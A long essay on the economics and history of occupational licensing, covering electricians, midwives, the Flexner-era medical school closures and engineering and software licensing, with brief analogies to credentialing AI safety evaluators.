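A law that kept careless electricians out would bring the careful ones back. Each hour of careful work would add $20 of value, and each hour of careless work prevented would remove $10. Hayne Leland worked out in 1979 that a minimum standard of this kind is most likely to do more good than harm when customers care a great deal about quality, place little value on poor service, and won't buy much less if the price rises, and when good quality costs little to provide. Surgery seems to meet the first three conditions much better than hair braiding does.

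Some customers lose even when a licensing standard does good overall. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1986 model by Carl Shapiro in which licensing helps some consumers at the expense of others, who face higher prices. For example, a tenant who is happy to have a careless electrician fix a light switch for $40 may be worse off if licensing raises the price.

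Bad work can also harm people other than the client. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the example of construction, which can injure passersby. Clients have no reason to pay for all the safety passersby would want, so the market provides too little of it even if clients can judge builders perfectly. An evaluator who misses a dangerous capability in a model creates the same kind of problem, since most of the people at risk aren't her clients.

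### Who writes the standard?

Milton Friedman's objection to occupational licensing, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), was mainly political. Electricians earn their whole living from one trade, so they care a lot about its rules, while households buy a little from dozens of trades and won't attend a hearing about wiring exams. Practitioners therefore do most of the lobbying and usually staff the licensing board as well. Friedman expected them to write rules that suited people already in the trade.

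Spence's model shows why this is a serious worry. A requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, but people who already have their diplomas lose nothing when the requirement for newcomers goes up, and they gain if fewer newcomers arrive. US states often exempt existing workers when they introduce a license, then raise the requirements later. Kleiner and Soltas note that the costs then fall on later entrants, which fits with how often people already in an occupation support licensing. Leland, who partly agreed with Friedman, thought that a profession left to set its own minimum standard would probably set it too high.

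Friedman preferred certification in most cases. A household that wanted assurance could hire a certified electrician, and the tenant with the broken switch could hire whoever she liked. This deals with Akerlof's problem fairly well, because customers can tell certified electricians from uncertified ones. But it doesn't protect the passersby, or customers who underestimate the danger, such as a homeowner who hires a handyman to do electrical work.

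So economic theory doesn't settle whether a license is worthwhile. That depends on how much a particular rule improves quality and how many people it keeps out.

### What licensing does to wages and entry

Because license holders may be more determined than other workers, Kleiner and Soltas compared states instead of individuals. Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, for example, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico doesn't. They used the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey that has asked about licenses since 2015, to estimate the share of workers in each occupation and state who held one. They then looked at cases where an occupation was more heavily licensed in a state than would be expected from the state's overall licensing rate and the occupation's national rate.

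"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that going from no licensing to full licensing raises wages in an occupation by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%. Workers get about 0.4 more years of schooling on average, with more vocational associate's degrees and graduate degrees and fewer bachelor's degrees. Young workers also enter the occupation later, and the delay is much longer than the extra schooling would explain.

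Kleiner and Soltas then used these figures to judge whether licensing leaves people better off. If a license made an occupation more attractive, more people would choose it, so the drop in employment suggests that workers lose on balance. Higher wages offset only about 60% of the cost of the required training. If licensed work were better by enough to justify its price, consumers would spend more on it, but the three estimates above imply that spending falls by about 16%. Consumers do seem willing to pay more for licensed work, but only by enough to offset about 80% of the price increase. Overall, licensing destroys about 12% of the value that people get from the occupation's work, and workers bear 70% of the loss.

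These results assume that states differ in their licensing rules for more or less arbitrary reasons. They also leave out effects on passersby and misinformed homeowners, because the method infers the value of quality from what customers are willing to pay. And they apply to marginal occupations, which some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas say the main estimates are uninformative about physicians and lawyers. When they extrapolate to occupations that every state licenses, they estimate that a license raises customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. This goes beyond the data, but it suggests that states have tended to license the right occupations first.

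These results conflict with the study summarized in Work in Progress, in which the sociologist Beth Redbird found neither a wage premium nor a drop in entry. In her dissertation, *The new institutionalism of occupations*, she used thirty years of data and argued that a license creates institutions that help people get into an occupation. This could happen if, for example, a teenager who wants to become an electrician but knows none finds it easier to follow a published list of courses and exams than to persuade somebody to take him on. But Redbird also mentions ongoing research suggesting that women enter licensed occupations in greater numbers but get stuck at the low end of the pay scale, because licensing reduces their mobility.

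*A Response to “New Closed Shop”* (Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons, 2018) replied that earlier studies had generally found the opposite, with employment falling and wages and prices rising when a job starts to require a license. (Morris Kleiner also coauthored the study of US states, so the two aren't independent.) Part of the disagreement may come from timing. If a new law exempts everyone already working and the requirements rise only later, employment could take years to fall, and a study of the period around the law's passage could miss much of the effect. I still wouldn't dismiss Redbird's result, because the mechanism she proposes is plausible where people used to enter a trade through personal contacts, which is partly how AI safety hires. On balance, the evidence suggests that licensing raises wages and lowers employment in occupations where states disagree about whether to require it,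 but how far this generalizes is quite uncertain.

### Does quality improve?

Farronato and her coauthors studied a US website where households post home improvement jobs and electricians, painters and other workers bid for them. Their data covered over a million requests made over more than eight months. Workers could upload proof of a license, and the site showed customers a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The delay created a natural experiment, because the worker was equally licensed before and after the badge appeared. If customers cared about the license, they should have hired the same worker more often once they could see the badge.

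Workers were not detectably more likely to be hired after a license badge appeared, but their chances jumped after they got a first review. In a separate national survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1% named licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61% were sure that the worker they hired had a license, and most of those had learned it when they signed the contract. Customers may have assumed that everybody was licensed. In the final version of the study, from 2024, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that customers treat licenses and reviews as substitutes, so the badge may matter more for a worker with no reviews yet.

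These findings cover only what customers notice, and a license could raise quality in ways they don't. So Farronato and colleagues also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Stricter rules were associated with fewer bids and higher prices, but not with better ratings, and customers were no more likely to use the site again. They acknowledge that ratings miss some kinds of harm. A customer may give five stars to an electrician whose neat-looking wiring starts a fire eight years later. Very rare disasters might not show up even in a dataset this large.

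Most earlier research on quality had similar results. Farronato and her coauthors list studies of electricians, contractors, dentists, accountants and other workers that found stricter rules had no benefit or a negative effect, and they call positive findings rare. In the dental study, military recruits who had grown up in the strictest states had no better teeth than recruits from elsewhere, though the rules appeared to raise the price of basic dental work.

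The strongest evidence that licensing can improve the quality of work comes from childbirth. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the laws that 22 states passed between 1900 and 1940 requiring midwives to hold a license. Most women then gave birth at home with one attendant, a midwife or a doctor, so a death could be linked to that person's work more directly than in a modern hospital. About 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. The study compared the change in death rates after each law with the trend in states that hadn't changed their rules, and found that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%.

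Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws affected only those births, and didn't change how many mothers used a midwife, deaths among midwives' patients fell by about 18%.

States that licensed midwives might also have been improving hygiene or fighting epidemics, which could have made the laws look more effective than they were. Anderson and colleagues therefore checked deaths that midwives couldn't have prevented, from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to pregnancy. These deaths should have fallen if doctors and the public were generally learning about antiseptics, but licensing had no detectable effect on them. Maternal deaths also hadn't been falling faster in these states before the laws passed. Something else could have changed at the right time in each state, but historical evidence of this kind is rarely more convincing.

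The laws varied widely. In eight of the 18 states with usable data, a midwife could get her license after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and a reputation for calling a doctor when a birth went wrong. Five states required an exam, and five required graduation from a school of midwifery. The lightest rules alone cut deaths by about 5%. The estimated reduction was larger in states that required graduation, but too imprecise to show that the extra schooling saved more lives. Much of the benefit seems to have come from teaching midwives to keep clean and to know when to send for help.

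This may also explain why the midwife study and the home improvement study disagree. The midwife laws set a minimum standard where there had been none, in work where poor hygiene could kill. Most of the other studies examine stricter rules added to existing ones. The first few requirements may remove the worst practitioners and teach the most important precautions, while later ones mostly add cost. If so, whether licensing works depends on what the license requires and what it replaces.

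The midwife laws appear to have saved lives, which is awkward for anyone who judges a credential by its supporters' motives. Friedman would have recognized the politics, since doctors and health officials campaigned for the laws and some doctors wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Studies from the time suggested that mothers did worse with doctors than with trained midwives, because doctors overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence to resist the laws.

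### Who gains from a credential, and who can't get one?

A license that excludes some members of a group can help others in the same group. Some US licenses are closed to people with felony convictions, so holding one of these licenses shows that a person has no such conviction. Without that evidence, an employer who can't check criminal records may suspect Black men in general of having one, and pay them less or turn them down. *Occupational Licensing Reduces Racial and Gender Wage Gaps* (Blair and Chung, 2017, early draft) estimates that licensing cut the wage gap between Black and white men by 43%, and the gap between women and white men by 36% to 40%. Black men gained especially from licenses closed to felons. For women, felony rules made no difference, and the gain came partly from the training that went with the license.

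*Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025) supports the explanation about criminal records. The pay premium for licensed Black men was largest in occupations that restrict felons, particularly at small businesses and in states with "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about convictions on application forms. Employers in those settings would have trouble learning about criminal records in some other way.

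The same license keeps everyone with a felony conviction out of the occupation, including those who would do the job well. These people aren't counted among the licensed workers whose pay has risen. *A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) presents a theoretical model of this trade-off. The best level of difficulty is somewhere between a license so easy to get that it screens out nobody and one so hard that it screens out everybody. The pay premium is higher for groups that find the license harder to get, because holding it is then stronger evidence of the holder's ability. A Black man may gain more from a license than a white man does, partly because the requirements exclude more Black men.

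The 2017 draft also contains a result that counts against Friedman's preference for voluntary certificates. White men earned as much extra from certification as from a license, but women and Black men gained less from certification than from a license. Certification, which employers may ignore, seems to give the least help to the workers employers are most inclined to doubt.

Other barriers have little to do with the work. Farronato and her coauthors cite research on Vietnamese manicurists and the case of hair braiders in South Dakota as examples of licensing that kept people from offering services customers wanted. A nail care exam given in English also tests the applicant's English, and a cosmetology course may teach a hair braider little about braiding.

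### Three tests for a credential

One test of any credential is whether it predicts performance. An employer could compare the work of evaluators with and without a particular degree, but only if it hires some of each or sets both groups the same task. An employer that has always required the degree has no data on how people without it perform, however many good graduates it has hired. The degree should also be compared with the best affordable alternative, such as a structured interview, rather than with random selection.

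Another test is whether requiring the credential raises the quality of the work people receive. A credential can predict performance and still fail this test. If a degree merely identifies people who were already able, sending everyone through the course costs a great deal without improving anyone's work. A requirement can also raise prices so much that some customers go without or do the job themselves, and their results belong in the calculation. The best evidence comes from comparing the same work before and after a rule, or with and without it, using outcomes that matter, such as deaths in childbirth. Star ratings are a weaker measure, and the number of certificate holders doesn't measure quality.

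The remaining test is how many competent people the credential excludes and what stopped them, since the rule is meant to exclude only people who can't do the work. In the institute's case, it turned away 80 competent people. The obstacle might have been money, language, a criminal record or having learned the job somewhere other than a university. The number of competent people excluded is usually the hardest figure to get. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing cuts employment in an occupation by 29%, but their data can't show how many of the missing workers would have been good at the job.

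## What happened when medicine restricted who could practice?

Kleiner and Soltas could learn little about physicians by comparing states, because every state now licenses them. In 1900, state licensing rules varied widely. By 1923, about half of American medical schools had closed, and most states refused to license graduates of the worst schools. Death records and lists of doctors survive from those years, so economists have been able to study how the changes affected patients.

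### Medicine before the reforms

In the mid-nineteenth century, a sick American could choose among several competing kinds of doctors. "Regular" physicians bled people and gave them strong drugs, often containing mercury. Homeopaths gave tiny doses of substances that would cause similar symptoms in a healthy person, and eclectics used mainly plant remedies. Osteopaths, who manipulated bones and joints, appeared toward the end of the century. Few treatments of any kind worked, but homeopathic doses did less harm than bleeding.

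State law gave patients little help in choosing a doctor. *Shut Down and Shut Out* (Moehling, Niemesh and Thomasson, 2019) reports that in 1849 only New Jersey and the District of Columbia had meaningful licensing. Most states let graduates of any chartered medical school practice, and charters were easy to get, so a school that sold diplomas was in effect selling licenses.

Medical schools were a good business. Many were proprietary, meaning that the professors owned them and divided the fees. Abraham Flexner (1910), in *Medical Education in the United States and Canada*, writes that such a school needed little more than a cheap hall, some benches and a box of odd bones. Professorships were worth buying because former students sent their old teachers patients for consultations. One professor in Louisville agreed to pay $3,000 for a combined chair of physiology and gynecology, then objected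 when the school gave him only physiology, because the referrals came with gynecology.

The university schools were not much better. At Harvard, a student could graduate after passing five of nine oral quizzes, each five minutes long. Only a quarter of the physicians who took the entrance exam for the army or navy medical service passed.

By Flexner's count, the United States and Canada had produced 457 medical schools in little more than a century, and 155 were still open. The United States had one doctor for every 568 people, while Germany had about one for every 2,000.

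### How the schools came to close

Some universities raised their standards before anyone required it. In the 1870s Harvard lengthened its medical course to three years and added laboratory work. Enrollment fell, so the university took over the medical school's finances and paid the professors salaries. Johns Hopkins opened its medical school in 1893 and required a bachelor's degree for entry, then laboratory training and two years of clinical instruction.

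The states meanwhile revived their licensing boards. By 1900 only Alaska had no rules, but just 22 states required both a diploma and an exam. A board that accepted diplomas also had to decide which schools were good enough, and few boards could inspect all 150. The American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of regular physicians, offered to do it for them. It set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904, surveyed the schools in 1906 and then rated them A, B or C. As a private body, the AMA couldn't close a school, but by 1914, according to Moehling and colleagues, 31 states refused to license graduates of C schools, which gave the AMA's ratings much the same effect as a law.

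In 1908 the AMA's council also suggested an outside study to the Carnegie Foundation, which funded work on higher education. The foundation hired Flexner, an educator who had run a private school and had no medical training. His study covered every school in both countries and recorded their entrance requirements, enrollment, teachers, income, laboratories and access to hospital patients. The foundation checked each detail against the AMA's inspections, so the study was not wholly independent of the association. It also measured what the schools had, and didn't follow their graduates into practice.

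Flexner's main argument was that a school living on fees couldn't afford to teach modern medicine, however devoted its staff. A modern laboratory department, such as anatomy or pathology, cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Five of them would cost $50,000 to $75,000, and teaching the clinical years would cost as much again, even if somebody else paid for the hospital. A school of 250 students therefore needed $100,000 to $150,000 a year, but could expect only about $40,000 in fees. Nearly half of the existing schools had total incomes below $10,000, which would barely pay for one department.

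Flexner calculated how many schools the country needed by allowing one new doctor for every 1,500 people added to the population and one for every two doctors who died. New England had grown by about 75,000 people in a year and lost about 150 doctors, so it needed 50 new doctors for growth and 75 as replacements, and two schools could train all 125. For the whole country he estimated roughly 2,000 graduates a year from about 30 schools, compared with 4,442 graduates in 1909. He wanted each school to be a real department of a university, with a hospital under its control. Entrants would need two years of college, except in the South, where he would accept a high school education for the time being.

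Owners of cheap schools had long argued that their schools gave poor boys a chance to become doctors. Henry Pritchett, the Carnegie Foundation's president, replied in his introduction to the report that this was really an argument for low-quality schools. He may have been right about the owners' motives, but his reply doesn't address poor students who were willing to do the training but couldn't afford it.

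Medical schools had started closing well before Flexner's report. Their number, excluding osteopathic schools, peaked at 166 in 1904 and had fallen by about 10% when he wrote. A dozen had closed within the past year, and the number of medical students had dropped by more than a fifth since 1904. He thought much of this happened because the spread of laboratories had made proprietary schools unprofitable. Moehling and colleagues cite the historian Kenneth Ludmerer's view that the report didn't start the transformation but probably pushed some legislatures to act. Philanthropy also mattered because schools needed money to survive. In 1919 the General Education Board, a Rockefeller foundation, put the minimum cost of a small up-to-date school at $1 million. About 80 American schools remained in 1923, many more than Flexner had wanted. The number of new doctors fell from 5,700 in 1906 to 2,700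 in 1921.

### Did patients do better?

Of the three tests for a credential, whether it predicts performance is the hardest to apply here, partly because neither exam marks nor laboratory budgets measure what happened to patients. The military exams suggest that an ordinary medical degree had been poor evidence of competence. It is less clear whether the reformers' judgments of schools were better evidence. In 1906, graduates of a Chicago school with no entrance requirement, no laboratory teaching and no hospital did better before the state boards than those of any other school in the city. The exams may have rewarded cramming, or the missing laboratories may have mattered less than the reformers believed. Flexner leaned toward the first explanation, complaining that the boards had made teachers conscientious mainly in the manner of a "drillmaster."

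*Reporting versus Reputation* (Andrews, 2022) finds that existing beliefs and doctors' established reputations were the main obstacles to patients using the published evaluations to choose a doctor. A family that had trusted its doctor for twenty years had little reason to leave him just because an evaluation criticized his medical school. This counts somewhat against Friedman's preference for informing customers and letting them choose.

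*Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on whether the closures improved care. It studied American counties from 1900 to 1930 and gave each a score that rose when more schools closed, when they were nearer and when they had produced more graduates. For example, if a school graduating 60 doctors a year closed in 1912, a county 100 miles away had probably been getting some of those doctors, while a county 1,000 miles away had not. The study compared changes in high-scoring and low-scoring counties, much as the midwife study had compared states.

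Medical school closures within 300 miles of a county reduced its number of doctors per person by 4%. The loss would have been larger, but doctors moved into the affected counties and older ones put off retirement. Infant mortality fell by 8%, and mortality among everyone else fell by 4%. Clay and her coauthors suggest that losing badly trained doctors may have saved lives. Since a county's death rate includes people who couldn't find or afford a doctor, the figures include any harm from the shortage, on average.

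These effects are surprisingly large. If 4% fewer doctors meant 8% fewer infant deaths, the missing doctors must have been dangerous, or something else was improving in the same places. Cities were cleaning up their water and milk in these years, and if they did so faster near the schools that closed, the estimates would be too high. An earlier version of the study, *Medical School Closures and Health Care Market Adjustment* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2023), counted closures within 200 miles, because about 90% of graduates practiced within that distance of their school. It found 2.3% fewer doctors, 4.2% fewer infant deaths and 3% fewer deaths overall. Both versions found fewer infant deaths, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

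The earlier version also provides some evidence that the closures caused the drop in doctors. The number of young doctors fell by 5.5%, more than twice the overall rate, as expected if new graduates had stopped arriving. The overall drop was about the same after the researchers excluded counties with a closed school or within 50 miles of one, so it doesn't just reflect professors leaving town. Practical nurses, who had less training than professional nurses, became more common in the affected counties and seem to have taken over some of the work.

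A 2005 study by Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim looked at state licensing laws instead of school closures. As Moehling and colleagues summarize it, the laws reduced entry, raised doctors' incomes relative to other occupations, and lowered mortality from diseases that physicians could treat. With the study of midwives, that makes three studies of different rules, using different methods, in which a higher minimum standard appears to have saved lives in this period. None is conclusive, but together they make a fairly strong case.

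### Who lost the chance to practice?

Law and Kim found that only two licensing rules affected the number of doctors. One required a four-year medical course, which nearly every surviving school had already adopted by 1900. The other required two years of college before medical school and had a much larger effect.

The college rule hurt women most. In 1900 women were 6% of physicians nationally and 18% in Boston. By 1940 their national share had fallen to 4%. Over those four decades the number of doctors grew by more than 30,000, but the number of women doctors grew by only about 300.

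Using records of every medical school from 1893 to 1940, Moehling and colleagues identify two causes, one of which was school closures. In 1895, eight women's colleges taught 41% of all female medical students, but only one of them was still open after 1918. Coeducational schools with many women also closed more often than others. Much of this seems to have been about money, since these schools tended to be small and poor. Among schools of similar size, resources and course length, those with many female students were no more likely to close.

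The other cause was that the surviving schools admitted fewer women. Schools adopted the college rule in different years, so Moehling and her coauthors could compare schools in the same way. The rule cut women's share of enrollment by 2.1 percentage points, from about 5%.

A shortage of qualified women doesn't explain the decline in women's enrollment very well. The gap between the numbers of men and women finishing college stayed about the same, except during the First World War. Several medical schools admitted many more women during the war, then cut the numbers again in the 1920s. Northwestern's medical school later had a quota of four women a year, because students dissected bodies in teams of four and the school thought mixed teams improper. At Tufts, women were 26% of the graduates in 1902 and 60% of those with honors, but by 1910 their share of enrollment had fallen from 25% to 8%.

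Scarce places probably made it easier for medical schools to discriminate against women. A school that needs fees loses money when it turns away a capable woman, but it loses nothing once half of its competitors have closed and more men apply than it can take. This remains a guess because the records don't list applicants, but it suggests that an entry requirement can lead schools to exclude people who meet it.

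When a medical school closed, Black students had fewer alternatives than white students because most white schools wouldn't admit them. The United States had seven Black medical schools in 1910, according to *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors*, and Flexner judged five of them to be "in no position to make any contribution of value." He recommended keeping only Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. The Marshall Project's *The Black Mortality Gap and a Century Old Document* (2021) notes that one reason he wanted Black patients to receive care was to keep them from infecting white people. By 1923 the other five schools had closed. Hoptown Chronicle's *Only 1.6% of US doctors were Black in 1906* reports that 29% of the South's Black physicians had trained at schools that closed within a few years of the report.

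The five schools were weak, and Knoxville Medical College had produced 26 graduates in ten years. By 1906, an Association of American Medical Colleges rule requiring entrants to have a high school diploma had also begun to reduce Black enrollment. Some of the schools would probably have failed even without the report. *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral et al., 2020) estimates how many doctors the five might have trained by 2019 had they stayed open. It assumes that each school's annual number of graduates would have started at its historical average, between 3 and 11, and risen by a fixed number every year until it reached 100.

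| Assumed growth per school | All five schools | Only the two still open in 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 more graduates each year (Howard and Meharry, 1930–2019) | 27,773 | 10,587 |
| 1.3 more graduates each year (Morehouse, 1985–2019) | 35,315 | 13,403 |

The slower growth rate is less cautious than it appears, because the projection applies the combined growth of Howard and Meharry to each closed school. Together, the two schools went from about 100 graduates a year to 181, so their combined annual total grew by an average of 0.9 each year. Halving that rate would reduce the first figure to about 15,000. The projection also assumes that the closed schools would have found the money to meet modern standards, and that nobody who lost a place became a doctor some other way. Not all of the graduates would have been Black, either. In 2019, 71% of graduates from Howard, Meharry and Morehouse were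 Black.

The number of Black doctors lost is very uncertain, but even 10,000 would have mattered to a profession that was still less than 8% Black in 2019. The mortality figures are also averages for whole counties, so they might improve even if Black patients, whom many white doctors refused to treat, did worse.

### Better science or more powerful doctors?

The sociologist Paul Starr told the best-known version of this history in *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982). He argued that scientific progress gave doctors a claim to authority, but that to become so powerful and well paid they also had to get the public to defer to them and stop fighting among themselves. Regular physicians won many licensing laws only after they agreed to share the boards with homeopaths and eclectics. As doctors came to depend on hospitals and on referrals from colleagues, they had more reason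 to stay on good terms with the local medical society. The Marshall Project makes a similar but harsher argument, that the AMA was already trying to make medicine more exclusive and that the report let it do so in the name of improvement.

The reformers argued that medical work had changed. A doctor who could culture bacteria or read a microscope slide could recognize diseases that an older colleague could only guess at, and lectures alone couldn't teach those skills. If that was so, schools without laboratories had to improve or close, regardless of who gained from it. The mortality estimates support this view. So does Harvard's decision to raise its standards even though it lost students as a result, although a rich university could afford to lose their fees more easily than a proprietary school could.

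Science explains fairly well which schools closed, but not why Northwestern admitted only four women a year or why Flexner set a target of 2,000 graduates. A standard meant only to ensure quality would admit everyone who met it, whether that was 2,000 people or 6,000. Flexner argued for limiting the number because crowds of cheap doctors made it hard for good ones to earn a living, much as careless electricians drive out careful ones in Akerlof's market. That is a reason to remove bad doctors, but once they are gone, a limit on good ones mostly protects the incomes of those already in practice, as one would expect from Starr's account. BFI's *Physician Competition* (2026), a research brief from the University of Chicago, describes caps on medical school places as still regulating the supply of doctors, although physicians' control over entry has been weakening since the late 1980s.

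### The conditions that helped

Medicine's rules worked as far as they did partly because of when they were introduced. By 1900 doctors had antiseptics, an antitoxin for diphtheria and laboratory tests for several infections, and the list was growing. A longer course could therefore teach students things that saved lives, whereas in 1850 it would mostly have taught them more about ineffective treatments such as bloodletting. AI safety has some useful tests and methods, but its research topics changed so much between 2020 and 2025 that it is hard to say which tests and methods a course should require.

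Researchers could also eventually check whether the new rules had helped patients, because governments recorded deaths by place and often by cause, even though a single family couldn't tell whether its doctor was to blame for a death. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the harm that follows when an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, and the most serious cases may be too rare to show which evaluators do the job well.

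Finally, some schools could already teach the new medicine. Johns Hopkins had been open for seventeen years when the report came out, and its graduates were already staffing and rebuilding other schools. Flexner counted about thirty schools that offered distinctly better training than the rest. AI safety still trains people largely through short fellowships and on the job, so if a law required a long specialized degree today, few universities would be ready to teach it.

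## Why did licensing reach some engineers and hardly any programmers?

All American doctors need a license, whoever employs them, but not all engineers do. An engineer who designs a highway bridge for a county usually needs a license or a boss who has one. An engineer who designs brakes for a car manufacturer usually doesn't, and neither does the programmer who writes the software that controls them. A mistake by any of the three could kill strangers, so danger alone can't explain who needs a license.

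### How engineers came to need licenses

Wyoming passed the first state law licensing engineers in 1907, without a disaster to prompt it. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, report that trained engineers worried about water speculators who called themselves engineers, and that the law was meant to ensure that irrigation work was done properly. Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, says instead that people with no engineering background were filing mining permits. After the law passed, the state engineer noticed a change in the maps and plans submitted with applications.

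The American Society of Civil Engineers supported Wyoming's law but otherwise resisted state licensing until 1910, when it wrote a model law. Many civil engineering associations then came to support licensing because they wanted a say in which parts of their work the states would regulate. Employers mostly opposed strict rules but, according to Hur and colleagues, would accept licensing if they could keep using unlicensed engineers for most tasks.

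States were slow to license engineers. By 1917, only three had followed Wyoming, according to Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Licensed Engineers for 100 Years* counts 28 states with licensing laws in 1934 and 17 more that passed them between 1935 and 1940.

Two disasters sped up the licensing of engineers. In March 1928 the St. Francis Dam in Los Angeles County failed and killed an estimated 400 people, and the next year California passed a law covering civil engineers. But California's engineers had already wanted a law. According to Engineering and Science, they got a broader bill through the legislature in 1925, and it failed only because a clerical error kept it from reaching the governor.

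The other disaster was the explosion in March 1937 that killed nearly 300 students and teachers at a school in New London, Texas. A faulty gas connection caused it, but SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers* notes that people believed poor engineering was partly to blame. Legislators worried that the public couldn't tell who was qualified to practice. They passed an engineering law as emergency legislation, and the governor signed it on May 28, about ten weeks after the explosion, according to *The Texas Engineering License* (2013). Luna notes that other states sometimes took more than four years to agree on a similar act. When Texas passed its law, 40 states already had laws it could use as models.

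The Texas law was stricter about titles than about competence. Only licensed people could call themselves engineers, but the state required no exam until 1992, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. For the 55 years before that, the board judged applicants on education and experience. The board says the state added exams because Texas engineers were having trouble getting licensed elsewhere.

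Texas also passed a law after the explosion requiring gas companies to add a strong-smelling chemical to natural gas. This law probably did more than licensing to prevent another explosion like the one in New London, since people can smell a leak whether or not a licensed engineer connected the pipe.

### What the license requires, and who can do without it

A professional engineer (PE) usually starts with an accredited four-year degree. Near graduation, the student takes a Fundamentals of Engineering exam, which covers the science that most branches share. She then works for about four years, collects recommendations from licensed engineers and takes a second exam in her branch.

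A licensed engineer can approve designs that need a state agency's acceptance before construction. Hundreds of people may work on a bridge, but Knight and Leveson (2002) point out in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that only the person who authorizes the plans for submission needs a license. That engineer takes on legal liability, and the state can fine her or take her license away. In most states the license says only "Professional Engineer," so a civil engineer must decide for herself whether she is competent to approve a power system, though the state can punish her if she gets this wrong.

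Most engineers never approve such plans, and many state laws exempt them from licensing through the industrial exemption, which typically covers employees of utilities and manufacturers. Texas added its version in 1965, and the board says industry was the main group asking for it. Knight and Leveson write that nearly all states exempt engineers employed by companies, but *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* counts fourteen states with no industrial exemption. State licensing laws generally don't bind federal employees either, although the Army Corps of Engineers requires a license for its higher-level posts.

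The share of engineers with a license therefore varies a lot by branch. The shares in this table come from Hur and colleagues, and the exam counts are sums of figures in *Squared* (2026), published by NCEES, the national council of licensing boards that runs the exams.

| Branch | Licensed, 1995 | Licensed, 2012 | First-time takers of the PE exam, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 44% | 31% | 13,216 |
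| Electrical and computer | 9% (electrical only) | 9% (electrical only) | 2,825 |
| Industrial | 8% | 9% | 95 |

The drop among civil engineers may not be real, because the 1995 figures come from the boards' council and the 2012 figures from a household survey. The gap between civil engineers and the other two branches is much too large to be explained by the difference in sources.

The number of Americans who hold an engineering license is harder to determine. NCEES counted 1,021,124 licenses in 2025, but an engineer who works in five states may hold five of them. Its count of 537,991 resident licensees should include each person only once, but it includes all 174,254 licenses from twelve jurisdictions that don't separate residents from nonresidents. The number of license holders is probably between 364,000 and 538,000.

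Since unlicensed engineers can do most of the work, the license shouldn't raise pay much. Hur and colleagues scored each state's rules on education, experience and exams, and compared engineers' pay across states from 2001 to 2012. Engineers in the strictest states earned about 2% more, but the gap was too small to distinguish from zero after the researchers adjusted for engineers' characteristics and other differences between states. If a license raises pay mainly by keeping competitors out, this result is compatible with the much larger wage effect that Kleiner and Soltas found across many occupations. However, Hur and colleagues measured only how strict each state's law was, not who held a license, which probably makes their estimate too low.

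The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants states to abolish the exemptions. Its *industrial exemptions* argues that every engineer in charge of work that could affect public safety should hold a license. That would benefit the society's members, but if the license protects the public, it is hard to see why a manufacturer's engineers can design a car's brakes without one. The best defense of the exemption is probably that a manufacturer can be sued if its product fails and tests it many times before selling it, which a county can't do with a bridge it builds once.

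### Software's attempts

Programmers had a credential before any state considered licensing them. In 1962 the Data Processing Management Association began offering a Certificate in Data Processing, which people earned partly by passing an exam. Employers could ignore it, and Knight and Leveson write that exams of this kind "have been widely ignored."

The Texas engineering board reserved the word "engineer" for license holders, while more and more programmers were calling themselves software engineers. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to NSPE (2018). At first applicants could qualify on experience alone, but Texas closed that path in 2006. From then until 2013, applicants had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering.

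The Texas board had asked the country's two main computing societies to help write a software exam. One of them, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), asked a panel for advice, and in May 1999 the ACM's council decided to oppose licensing for the time being. *Not Now, Not Like This* sets out the council's reasons. The board had told the panel that it wanted to assure public safety, but the panel concluded that nobody knew how to write a test that would assure it. An engineer who approves a building can check it against a building code, but programs had no equivalent. The Texas scheme also covered consultants but left out employees of the companies that made dangerous systems.

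Some council members suspected the engineering bodies of wanting new fee-payers. In Canada, engineers had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for starting a software engineering program outside its engineering college, a fight over jurisdiction in Abbott's sense. There was some reason to worry about who would run a licensing scheme, since Ontario had licensed about 300 software specialists by 2002, and most of them were engineers from related fields with little training in computer science.

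Dennis Frailey, who had advised the Texas board, argued in *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) that computing people should take part in licensing. He conceded that a license guarantees nothing, but said the same was true of a college degree. He was glad surgeons were licensed when he was about to have an operation, even though a license doesn't rule out bad surgery. He also thought licensing would force the field to write down what a competent practitioner should know, and that if computing people refused to help, someone else would write the rules. In one state, the senate had passed a bill letting trade schools award engineering degrees, including in software, after hearing mainly from a trade school lobbyist.

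ACM's council faced roughly the same choice as civil engineers had in 1910, when their society stopped resisting licensing and wrote a model law. The council considered whether licensing might help the field mature, but decided that the possible harm was greater, partly because people would take ACM's help with licensing as a sign that somebody did know how to assure safety. In 2000 ACM also withdrew from the committee it shared with the IEEE Computer Society.

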